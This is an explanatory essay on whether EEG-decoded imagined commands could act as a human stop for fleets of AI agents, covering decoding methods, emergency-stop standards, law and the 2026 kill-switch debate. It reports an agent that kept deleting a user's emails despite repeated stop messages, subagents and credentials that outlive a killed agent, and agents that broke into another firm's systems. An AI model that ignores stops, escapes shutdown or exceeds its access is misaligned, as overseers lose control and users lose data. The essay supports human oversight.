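# Can imagined commands read from scalp EEG serve as a human override for fleets of autonomous AI agents?

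## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a device or program, and engineers have used EEG-based BCIs to control spellers, wheelchairs, robotic arms and drones. A newer proposal would use these interfaces for safety. A person supervising many autonomous AI agents would stop or redirect them by imagining a movement, a picture or a word, and a program called a decoder would identify the command from the EEG.

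Suppose an operator at a shipping company wears a cap with 64 electrodes while watching sixty software agents. Some rebook freight, some write to suppliers, and a few change the company's own code. When a cluster of agents starts cancelling orders that it should have rerouted, the operator imagines saying the word "stop". The decoder has a few seconds of faint, noisy voltage from which to establish that the operator meant to give a command, and then which command. It must then pass the result to whatever mechanism can suspend the agents. The whole path from person to mechanism is the override channel. A missed stop occurs if the agents carry on after the operator imagines the command. For the rest of the shift the operator intends no command, a condition that BCI researchers call the idle state, and the decoder should output nothing. If the system carries out a stop during that time, the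 error is called a false activation.

The agents here are language models that can act. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists their core traits as autonomous planning, tool use, and interaction with an outside environment, alone or in groups. As of late 2026, such agents write and run code, work for hours without a new prompt, and start subagents to take over parts of a task. An agent fleet is many AI agents acting at once under one operator or organisation. Its size can change from minute to minute, so the operator may not know how many agents a "stop" has to reach.

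An override is a human command that takes precedence over whatever the agents are doing. It can stop them, pause them, or return the task to a human. It differs from steering, which is continuous control, and from approval, where an agent waits for permission before an action such as a payment. The three place quite different demands on a decoder. Small steering errors often do little harm, because the user sees the drift and corrects it a moment later. With approval, the system chooses when to ask, so the decoder only has to tell yes from no in one known stretch of EEG. An override comes rarely and without warning, from a person who may well be alarmed.

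### Where the idea comes from

EEG control of groups of machines began with swarms of robots and drones. In *Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2020) credit Karavas and Artemiadis, who in 2015 looked for signs of a swarm's collective behaviour in the EEG of its human supervisors and in 2017, with Larsson, combined EEG with a joystick. Jeong and colleagues then asked volunteers to picture a simulated swarm hovering, splitting, dispersing or aggregating. Later in 2020, the same laboratory at Korea University added imagined movements and imagined words in *Design of an EEG-based Drone Swarm Control System using Endogenous BCI Paradigms* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2020). One of the four words was "stop", an instruction to pause the mission. The proposal would apply this approach to software agents instead of drones.

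The motive is more recent. *Phase Lock*, a manifesto from October 2026 (Pugnet, 2026), describes a "bandwidth problem" in which AI grows more capable while people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet expects outside control of AI to hold for a few years at most and wants BCIs to couple human intentions to the machine directly. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a headband that picks up a researcher's half-formed reactions to a plot while an agent starts subagents to deal with them. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, which trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text.

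Both visions are of steering, and the bandwidth argument does not apply very well to an override. "Stop everything" is a single bit of information, which a keyboard can easily transmit. An EEG channel would need some other advantage, such as being faster or working when the operator cannot use their hands.

Nobody appears to have built an imagery override for software agents, and the closest published work has other aims. Chen and colleagues argue for agents as collaborative partners in assistive technology. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, present a monitor that checks decoded motor imagery for decoder confidence and logical safety before a robot acts on it. This is almost the reverse of an override, since the software vets the human's command. *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive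 AI* explicitly treats consumer EEG as a source of context about the user's mental state, not as a channel for commands. Similarly, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Robotic Cognitive Alignment* describes robots that hold back messages while EEG shows that the human is busy.

### What the electrodes pick up

A single nerve cell's signal is far too weak to measure at the scalp. EEG detects postsynaptic potentials, the small voltage changes in a cell when other cells signal to it, but only when many cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, change in step. The signal then crosses fluid, bone and skin, shrinking from millivolts to microvolts by the time it reaches an electrode (Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos, 2025, *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*).

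The same layers smear the signal sideways, so each electrode records a mixture from a wide patch of brain. Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos put the spatial resolution at 2–3 cm, which is generous for a raw recording. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* gives 6–9 cm for ordinary scalp potentials, and 2–3 cm only after a further computation that estimates the flow of current at the scalp. Electrodes on the surface of the brain resolve about 1 cm, according to *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, but they require surgery. The blur matters a great deal for imagined commands. EEG may be able to distinguish the brain areas that control the left and right hand because they lie on opposite sides of the head, but two words that use the same lips and tongue lack that separation.

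EEG is much better at timing, tracking changes within milliseconds. This lets researchers split the signal into rhythms by frequency. The mu and beta rhythms matter most for imagined movement. The mu rhythm occurs at roughly 8–13 cycles per second (Hz) over the areas that govern movement and touch, and the beta rhythm occurs at 13–30 Hz.

The electrodes also record signals from outside the brain. Talking, chewing and swallowing produce large muscle signals. The eye is positively charged at the front and negatively charged at the back, so every glance shifts an electric field near the forehead, and blinks produce high peaks. *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review* also lists the heartbeat as a source of contamination. Filtering by frequency removes only part of this contamination. Eye movements occupy about 3–15 Hz, according to *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, which overlaps the range of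 the mu rhythm.

An operator who scans sixty status panels moves their eyes constantly and probably tenses their jaw when something goes wrong. These movements produce electrical signals that can mask a real command, or that a decoder can mistake for one and cause a false activation, a risk that *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface* describes. A system could discard every contaminated stretch of EEG, but then it would miss any command that fell inside one. A decoder tested on healthy volunteers may also succeed partly because it has learned to detect facial twitches. That might be useful for a practical stop signal, but that part of its success would not be evidence that it can read imagined commands.

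### Three ways to imagine a command

Motor imagery means simulating a movement in the mind without making it. *Virtual Electroencephalogram Acquisition* cites Jeannerod's conclusion that motor imagery uses the same mechanisms as the unconscious preparation of a real movement. It changes the strength of the mu and beta rhythms, and a decoder is built to detect those changes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, imagining a left-hand movement meant "fly left". An agent operator might imagine clenching both fists to mean "pause all". These pairings are arbitrary, so the user has to learn them.

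In visual imagery, the user gives a command by picturing a scene. Lee and colleagues had volunteers picture a swarm spreading out as the command to spread out. This works well for drones because their commands can be pictured as formations. It is less obvious what an operator should picture to halt a batch of database queries, though a red light might work.

Speech imagery is the most natural fit for a "stop" command. *Characterization of Speech Imagery in Scalp EEG and Comparison with Motor Imagery* (2026) defines it as the motor imagery of speaking, with no visible movement of the mouth, and distinguishes it from inner speech, the verbal thinking that people direct at themselves. An override depends on this distinction because an operator may think "should I stop this one?" a dozen times an hour, and none of those thoughts should halt anything. The command should count only when the operator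 deliberately imagines saying the word, so the decoder has to distinguish speech imagery from inner speech even though the operator may not always keep them separate.

BCI researchers call all three endogenous because the signal starts with the user. *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope* distinguishes endogenous BCIs from exogenous ones, which rely on the brain's response to an outside stimulus. For example, a light that flickers at a fixed rate produces activity at the same rate in the visual areas of a person who looks at it. A flash that the person has been waiting for produces a positive wave, the P300, about 300 milliseconds later. An exogenous override would need a stop symbol flickering or flashing in view, and the operator would have to pay attention to it. Much of the appeal of imagery is that it needs no such display.

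### One decoding trial

The motor imagery experiment by Lee and colleagues follows a common sequence. A volunteer sits in front of a monitor, wearing 64 electrodes with conductive gel. A cross appears for 3 seconds, followed by a 2.5-second cue, which is a picture of a left hand, a right hand, both hands or feet. The screen then goes blank for 4 seconds, called the imagery window, while the volunteer imagines the movement. Each volunteer completes 200 trials, 50 for each command.

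The equipment took 1,000 readings a second from every electrode, and a filter removed interference at 60 Hz, the frequency of the mains supply. The researchers reduced the data to 100 readings a second and applied a band-pass filter, which keeps only a chosen range of frequencies. Jeong and colleagues used much the same procedure and kept 8–30 Hz, which covers the mu and beta rhythms. Lee and colleagues removed blinks with independent component analysis, which separates a recording into sources that vary independently of one another.

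What remains of each trial is a grid of 64 electrodes by 400 moments, or 25,600 numbers. That is far too many to learn from with 200 examples, so the next step boils them down to a few features. The method here, common spatial patterns, looks for a weighted sum of the electrodes that varies strongly during one kind of imagery and weakly during the others. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of the EEG in the two conditions (tables of how each pair of electrodes varies together), the method seeks weights $w$ that make the ratio

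$$\frac{w^{T} C_1 w}{w^{T} C_2 w}$$

as large or as small as possible. Variance is the right thing to measure because, in a signal that contains only certain rhythms, the variance is the strength of those rhythms, and imagined movement changes exactly that. Jeong and colleagues kept six weighted sums, three from each end of the scale, and used the logarithm of each one's variance. Four seconds of EEG had become six numbers.

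In the last step, a classifier called linear discriminant analysis multiplies the features by weights learned from earlier trials and adds the results to get a score. Both teams set each command against all the others, which gives one score per command, and the decoder outputs the command with the highest score. If a volunteer had spent the four seconds thinking about something unrelated, the decoder would still have produced left hand, right hand, both hands or feet, because "nothing" was not among the options.

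### What a test of a decoder measures

Lee and colleagues scored their decoder with five-fold cross-validation. They trained it on four fifths of the trials, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until every trial had been tested. The resulting accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing. Chance is 25% for four equally frequent commands and about 33% for three. In a small experiment, guessing can also score well above this level by luck. Over 200 trials with four commands, it averages 25% but reaches 30% or more roughly one time in sixteen.

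Plain accuracy can be very misleading when the outcomes are not equally frequent. If an operator intends a stop for ten seconds of an eight-hour shift, a useless decoder that never outputs anything is still correct more than 99.9% of the time.

A decoder's accuracy also depends on whose brain data it was trained on. A within-subject test trains and tests the decoder on the same person, while a cross-subject test trains it on some people and tests it on another. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (Csaky, 2023) examines both approaches, with separate models for each person, shared models for a group, and tests on a person left out of the training. Brain signals differ a lot between people, so the cross-subject test is usually harder. A company that wanted a new operator to start using the cap immediately would need good cross-subject results. Otherwise,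 the operator would need time for a calibration session first.

An offline test analyses stored recordings, so researchers can take their time cleaning the data and try several methods on the same trials. In an online test, the decoder runs while the user is imagining a command, and the user sees its output. Chen and colleagues stress that this feedback lets users learn to produce clearer signals, but a wrong output can also distract or frustrate them. The decoder must also handle blinks and coughs as they happen. Lee and colleagues tested their decoder offline.

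The trials were also cued. A picture on the screen signalled when the volunteers should begin, so the researchers knew which four seconds of EEG to analyse. In self-paced use, the person decides when to give a command, and the decoder has to search for it in the EEG all day, even though most stretches contain no command. An override has to be self-paced because no cue would signal that the agents are about to go wrong.

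## What a human override has to do

The red emergency button on a factory machine is self-paced too. Nobody may touch it for months, and then somebody needs it at once. Engineers have spent decades working out what such a device must do, and the numbers in their standards are a rough guide for an override of AI agents. These standards cover machinery and industrial equipment, though, and nobody has shown that the same numbers are right for software.

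### The emergency stop on a machine

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to work at all times and to take priority over every other function. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the device by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The emergency stop is a backup to guards and other protection and must not replace them.

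Pressing a typical emergency stop button forces two electrical contacts apart, which breaks a circuit that must be closed for the machine to run. A latch keeps the contacts open. A cut wire also breaks the circuit, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button.

An imagery override would struggle to match this. An imagined word can't stay pressed like a button, so software would have to keep the stop in force. The system could ask the operator to confirm each stop, which would reduce false activations, but then a single action would no longer be enough. ISO 13850 also provides for people whose hands are busy. Besides palm buttons, it allows pull cords, bars and, where nothing else is suitable, foot pedals, so an EEG channel for these operators would have to work better than a pedal.

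IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, each level is a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. Level 1 runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and level 2 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least level 1 or its equivalent in a related standard. An agent operator might well need the override more than once a year, and for such functions IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour instead. The per-demand ranges are still easier to compare with decoder tests, which count successes per attempt.

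The bands apply to the whole chain, from the sensor to the part that cuts the power. If the decoder misses a share $m_d$ of intended stops, and the mechanism behind it fails to enforce a share $m_e$ of those that it receives, the total share of missed stops is

$$1 - (1 - m_d)(1 - m_e).$$

If the decoder misses 10% of commands and the mechanism fails 1% of the time, the override fails 10.9% of the time, just outside level 1. Improving the mechanism cannot bring the total below the decoder's own 10%. Imagery also makes the person's brain part of the device, because the brain supplies the signal, whereas a button is separate from the finger that presses it. Tiredness, distraction and panic can therefore all make the device fail.

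Showing that a channel reaches either level takes a lot of testing. If an operator makes 29 attempts without a miss, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1 in 10. For 1 in 100, they need 299. The attempts should also come at unexpected moments during real work, since that is when an operator would use the override.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

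The wording of Article 14 seems to leave room for a brain signal. It sets no failure rate, time limit or limit on false stops, so performance figures alone could not show whether an EEG override complies. The "safe state" is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because halting an agent partway through a task may not leave things in one. For example, an agent halted after cancelling one freight booking but before making the next leaves the cargo without a ship.

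The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. A fleet that rebooks freight would probably not count as high-risk.

### A stop command that arrived and did nothing

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to use a phone to stop an OpenClaw agent and failed. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Yue had told the agent to look through an inbox, suggest what to delete, and do nothing until told to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to free up space, and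 the instruction to wait was lost.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete old emails. Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her later message telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there. Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the entire inbox was lost.

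Any person would have understood those three messages, but they had no effect. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows why. OpenClaw compared each incoming message with a short list of stop words, and a match ended the run directly, without waiting for the language model to read the message. Before the change, the list was "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", alongside a separate "/stop" command. The whole message had to match, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces, so "STOP OPENCLAW" failed because of the extra word. According to a reply on X that PC Gamer (2026) relayed, "stop" alone should have worked, but Yue never sent that.

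The three messages would therefore have been handled as ordinary chat. OpenClaw Lab's *Command Queue*, an unofficial copy of older documentation, describes a default setting that held new messages until the current run ended. If Yue's version worked this way, her orders to stop deleting emails were waiting for the deletion to finish.

PC Gamer questioned whether the incident happened, since the public evidence is Yue's screenshots. Either way, the code supports the central point that an operator could send a clear stop command and the software would not enforce it. Reading the operator's intention more accurately would not have fixed this, and replacing the phone with an EEG cap would have added a new source of error before the command reached the software.

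One advantage of a decoder over free text is that it chooses from a fixed set of outputs. Engineers could connect the "stop" output directly to the abort command, and a panicking operator could not phrase it wrongly. But a large stop button in the phone app would have the same advantage.

The incident also shows the risk of relying on repetition, because Yue's attempts all failed for the same reason. If each attempt failed independently one time in ten, three in a row would fail only once in a thousand. But a loose electrode or a frightened operator could spoil several EEG commands in a row.

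OpenClaw's developers responded quickly, but the first version of their fix still treated "do not do that" as ordinary chat. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list it as a new stop phrase, along with stop words in other languages. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists 20 English stop phrases, each of which must still be the entire message. "Stop deleting my emails" is not among them. By default, a message like that now reaches the agent during the run, but OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that it does not interrupt an action already under way.

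Such strict matching makes sense because a looser rule might abort the run when a user writes "don't stop until you've finished". Decoder designers face the same tradeoff when they set the confidence threshold for outputting a command. A higher threshold produces fewer false activations but misses more real stops.

According to the FAQ, a user who wants to end a background process that the agent has started should ask the agent to kill it. This falls well short of what an override needs, because it works only while the agent cooperates.

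### The kill-switch debate of 2026

Politicians and AI companies argued for much of the summer and autumn of 2026 about this kind of mechanism on a larger scale. In July two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The German broadcaster DW reports that the sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills that followed in September. The main worry was a frontier model beyond anyone's control, which is a bigger problem than one company's misbehaving agents, but many of the arguments apply to both.

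How hard it is to stop an AI system depends on who controls the machines it runs on. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer considers a global cutoff almost impossible. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, similarly argues that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A company's agent fleet usually falls between the local and global cases. The company controls the agents' accounts, but the model may run on a supplier's servers and the agents may act inside other firms' software.

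In November the security company CrowdStrike released a product that can block AI agents at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and the models that choose their next steps. A blocked agent's code still exists, but the agent can no longer use the model. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that a person must decide to cut off or reinstate an agent, and that the tool also blocks relaunches and access to the company's network. Controls over devices, identities, apps and browsers are still to come, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) presents the product as a foundation for coordinated containment.

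Those missing controls matter because stopping an agent can leave its subagents running and its credentials valid. By the time an operator intervenes, the agent may have started subagents and given them API keys, the codes that let one program use another. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that killing the parent agent does not stop its subagents. Copies of credentials stored in separate online services may also remain valid after a company disables the identity they came from, according to the Non-Human & AI Identity Journal.

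If the operator at the shipping company stops the agent that was cancelling orders, a subagent with its own key may continue to write to suppliers, and the cancelled orders stay cancelled. A complete stop would have to suspend all the related agents, revoke their credentials and quarantine them, and then someone would have to reverse the damage where possible. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that does part of this. Scribner reports that the switch halts the agent and blocks its credentials, and MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

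The override has to be independent of the agents so that they cannot evade it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends a separate control system outside the model's reasoning, which the agent cannot ignore or disable. With an EEG override, the decoder and the computer that runs it need the same protection. In the shipping example, a few agents change the company's own code, but they should not be able to change the program that decodes the operator's EEG.

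Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall a different arrangement, in which every data-centre chip would need a regular "keep-alive" message and would stop working without it. The emergency button's closed circuit works on the same principle. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, likewise recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that a fault halts the agents. Under this principle, an EEG cap that lost contact with the scalp would have to pause the fleet, so any loose electrode could cause a false activation. If the fleet kept running instead, the operator might not know that the override had stopped working.

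### Which agents, and on whose authority

MuleSoft's switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. An override for a fleet needs similar choices, since stopping all sixty agents when two have gone wrong is often wasteful. ISO 13850 requires the reach of each emergency stop to be clear to the people who use it. For agents, this means the system has to keep a live record of which agent started which, so that "stop this one" also stops its subagents.

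Stopping the whole fleet takes one bit of information, but picking one agent out of sixty takes almost six. A decoder with four commands, like the one that Lee and colleagues tested for drone swarms, supplies at most two bits per command, so picking one agent would take three commands in a row, which can distinguish 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 targets. If each command were decoded correctly 80% of the time, all three would be correct only 51% of the time. The operator could select the agents with a mouse and then imagine "stop", but clicking a stop button would be just as easy.

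An override also has to establish who gave the command. A factory can let anyone press the red button because people have to be in the building to reach it. But if a stop command travels over a network, an attacker who could imitate it could halt the company's work at will. An EEG cap alone does not solve this, because an ordinary command decoder cannot identify the wearer. The sensible solution is to have operators log in at the start of a shift and then cryptographically sign each command, because asking for a password during an emergency would cause delays and missed stops.

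Organizations must also settle who has the authority to stop the agents. An operator who needs a manager's permission does not really have an override, however well the decoder works. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the US proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may trigger a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

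### Speed and availability

Delay should be measured from when the operator begins to imagine the command until the last affected agent stops acting, which includes more than decoding time. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) sorts software switches by how long they take to work. The fastest kind is a flag in the program's own memory, which the program checks before every call to the model. It takes effect within milliseconds to a few seconds, and the post reserves it for cases where each call does irreversible damage.

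If each of sixty agents takes one action every five seconds, the fleet takes 12 actions a second. If a decoder needed a four-second imagery window, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the fleet would take 48 more actions before the stop reached the software. Pressing a key usually takes less than a second.

Some emergencies are much slower. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scribner reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and that they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before that break-in. A few seconds would have made no difference there, so EEG has no speed advantage over a key in either kind of emergency.

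The override must also be available throughout the shift. An EEG channel is unavailable while the operator puts on the cap, calibrates the decoder or takes a break. Even 99% availability leaves almost five minutes of an eight-hour shift uncovered, and those gaps may occur more often in emergencies, when muscle activity is most likely to mask the signal.

The override must also work for every operator on duty. Anyone can press a button, including a colleague who has stepped in for ten minutes, but a decoder that performs well on average across a team can still fail for the only operator on duty that night. The relevant figure is therefore the result for the worst-performing operator on the rota.

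### What a false activation costs

The acceptable number of false activations depends on what the agents are doing. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, gave Goldman the example of an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and reports anything interesting. If a false activation pauses that agent, it can resume a minute later and lose almost nothing.

In other fleets, a pause does damage. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a system of agents that investigate possible cyberattacks. Errors in that system block legitimate customers or let an attacker in. A false activation would leave alerts uninvestigated until someone noticed and restarted the agents. In the freight example, it could leave dozens of bookings half-finished. The Non-Human & AI Identity Journal observes that many security teams learn what harm a stop causes only after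 the work has stalled and nobody is sure how to recover.

A little decision theory makes the trade-off precise. Let $p$ be the probability, given the EEG, that the operator really meant to stop the agents. Let $F$ be the cost of a false activation and $H$ the harm from missing a real stop. Stopping is the better choice when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F + H}.$$

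For the website reader, a false activation might cost $10 and a missed stop $1,000. The system should then stop the agent whenever the probability that the operator intended a stop is above about 1%, so even a poor decoder could be useful. For a freight fleet at its busiest hour, each error might cost $20,000, which raises the threshold to 50%. A higher threshold makes the system ignore more intended commands, and the fleets that are expensive to interrupt are often the ones where a missed stop is expensive too.

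The harm from a false activation, $F$, also depends on what "stop" does. Hemingway tested a graceful pause alongside a hard stop, and the Non-Human & AI Identity Journal recommends graduated containment, which limits some of an agent's powers while the rest of its work continues. For instance, an imagined command might block payments and deletions for a minute while the operator checks the screen. A lower $F$ lets the system act on weaker evidence, but a partial pause may leave some harmful actions running.

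False activations also matter because someone will probably unplug an EEG cap that keeps halting the fleet for no reason. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where it is easy to build, because a shutdown loses them business. One needless pause per shift may be tolerable if it lasts a minute, but one a month may be too many if each stop leaves transactions unfinished. These limits are rough judgements, since neither the machinery standards nor Article 14 gives a figure. Working out a decoder's false activations per shift from its accuracy is a separate calculation.

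### The requirements in measurable form

The first five rows of the table depend mainly on the brain signal and the decoder. The last three depend mostly on the surrounding software, which would need the same work if the operator used a button. The choice of target depends on both.

| Requirement | What to measure | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Few missed stops | Share of intended stops, given without a cue, that the system does not carry out | At most 1 in 10 for level 1 of IEC 61508; at most 1 in 100 for level 2 |
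| Few false activations | Unintended stops per hour of idle state | About one per shift if a pause costs a minute; less than one a month if stops are costly |
| Short delay | Time from the start of imagery to the last agent's last action, including the slowest attempts | A few seconds where damage is fast and irreversible; a key press is the rival |
| Availability at every moment | Share of the shift in which the channel works, counting setup and calibration | The whole shift, or a button that covers the gaps |
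| Availability to every operator | Results of the worst-performing operator on duty | The same limits as above for each person |
| The right target | Share of commands that reach the intended agents and their subagents, and no others | "Stop all" must always work; one agent in sixty takes about six bits |
| Proof of who gave the command | Share of unauthorised commands that the system accepts | None, with a named person on record for every stop |
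| Independence from the agents | Success of the stop when agents ignore or resist it | No agent can alter the decoder, the channel or the stop mechanism |
| A complete and lasting stop | Actions by the agents, their subagents or their credentials after the stop | None until a person restarts them |

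## Motor imagery: how it is decoded and how accurately

Motor imagery has several large public datasets, so it offers the clearest evidence on whether an imagined command could meet the limit of one missed stop in ten. Most of these datasets use cued trials with two to four possible movements, an easier task than an override.

### What an imagined movement does to the EEG

While a person's hands are still, the activity of large groups of cells in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, rises and falls together, producing strong mu and beta rhythms. Preparing, making or imagining a movement disrupts this synchrony and weakens the rhythms, an effect called event-related desynchronisation.

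Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body. Imagining a left-hand movement therefore mainly weakens the rhythms over the right motor cortex, near an electrode position called C4, and imagining a right-hand movement mainly weakens them on the left, near C3. The area for the feet lies close to the midline. If $R$ is the power of a rhythm at rest and $A$ is its power during imagery, the size of the effect is

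$$\frac{A - R}{R} \times 100\%.$$

A fall from 10 units to 6 at C4 is a change of −40%. The rhythms also rise and fall for other reasons, such as drifting attention, so a decoder can't treat every fall as a command. Comparing the two sides of the head helps because a change in alertness usually affects both.

Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier (2026) point out in *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* that imagined and real movements share much of the same brain activity. This is a problem for an override because operators, unlike laboratory volunteers, don't keep their hands still. An operator who uses a mouse with the right hand weakens the rhythms near C3 all day, so an imagined right-hand movement could be hard to distinguish from ordinary clicking. Imagined foot movements might work better if the operator keeps their feet still.

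### Common spatial patterns

An electrode near C3 records a lot of unrelated background activity along with the rhythm beneath it. Suppose the rhythm has a variance of 10 during left-hand imagery and 4 during right-hand imagery, and the background adds 20. The electrode then records a variance of 30 in one condition and 24 in the other, a ratio of 1.25. If a neighbouring electrode records only the background, subtracting its signal leaves 10 and 4, which raises the ratio to 2.5.

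Common spatial patterns, the method used in the drone swarm experiments, find such combinations automatically. The variance ratio given earlier for this method is often rewritten as

$$\lambda = \frac{w^{T} C_1 w}{w^{T} (C_1 + C_2) w}.$$

The search for $w$ is the same, but $\lambda$ always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to read. It is the first movement's share of the total variance, and in the example it is 10/14, or about 0.71. The best weights solve the equation

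$$C_1 w = \lambda (C_1 + C_2) w,$$

which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. With 64 electrodes there are 64 solutions. Those with $\lambda$ near 0.5 are useless because the signal is equally strong in both conditions, so the decoder keeps only a few from each end.

Linear discriminant analysis then compares the log-variance features of a new trial, $f$, with their averages for each movement, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

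$$\text{score} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^{T} S^{-1} \left( f - \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2} \right).$$

Here $S$ describes how much the features vary among trials of the same movement, so unreliable features count for less. A positive score means the first movement and a negative score means the second.

The method's weak point is that it estimates $C_1$ and $C_2$ from few trials. A single cough can add so much variance that the method builds a filter for neck muscles instead of the motor cortex.

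### Covariance matrices and tangent space

A newer approach skips the search for filters and gives the classifier the whole covariance matrix of each trial. If $X$ holds the signals from one trial, with a row for each electrode and a column for each of $T$ moments, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{T} X X^{T}.$$

Its diagonal holds the variance at each electrode, and with 64 electrodes the matrix contains 2,080 different numbers.

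Comparing these numbers directly would be misleading. Suppose that the average variance at an electrode is 10. A trial with a variance of 20 is twice the average and a trial with 5 is half of it, so the two changes are equally large in proportion, yet the differences are 10 and 5. Taking the logarithm of the ratio to the average solves this, giving +0.69 and −0.69. Tangent-space projection does the same with entire matrices. In the notation used here, the version in Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Decoding in Context*, is

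$$s = \text{vech}\left[ \log\left( \bar{\Sigma}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma\, \bar{\Sigma}^{-1/2} \right) \right].$$

The matrix $\bar{\Sigma}$ is a kind of average over the training trials. Multiplying by its inverse square root on both sides turns an average trial into the identity matrix, and the matrix logarithm turns the identity into a matrix of zeros. The last step, vech, lists each distinct entry once and multiplies the off-diagonal entries by $\sqrt{2}$ because each appears twice in the matrix.

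The name comes from geometry. Covariance matrices form a curved space, and the projection flattens the region around their average, much as a city map flattens a small piece of the Earth. A linear classifier can then work with the flattened values.

### How accurate ordinary decoders are

Vasques and colleagues published a large comparison of these methods in July 2026. The volunteers imagined moving their left or right hand, so chance accuracy was 50%. The researchers trained and tested each decoder on EEG from the same person and recording session, using the signal from 0.6 to 2.0 seconds after the cue. They combined six kinds of features with various rescaling steps and classifiers, producing 864 complete chains, called pipelines, for the Cho2017 dataset and 1,000 for PhysionetMI.

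| Dataset | People | Best family average | Best single pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho2017 | 52 | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PhysionetMI | 109 | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Zhou2016 | 4 | 83.2% | 88.1% |

A family average covers every pipeline built on one kind of feature in one frequency band, including poor combinations. The best single pipeline is a better guide to what an engineer could achieve, although its score is slightly inflated because it was selected on the test data. Tangent-space features with a linear classifier scored highest on both large datasets. Common spatial patterns scored highest on Zhou2016, but that dataset has only four people, too few to conclude much.

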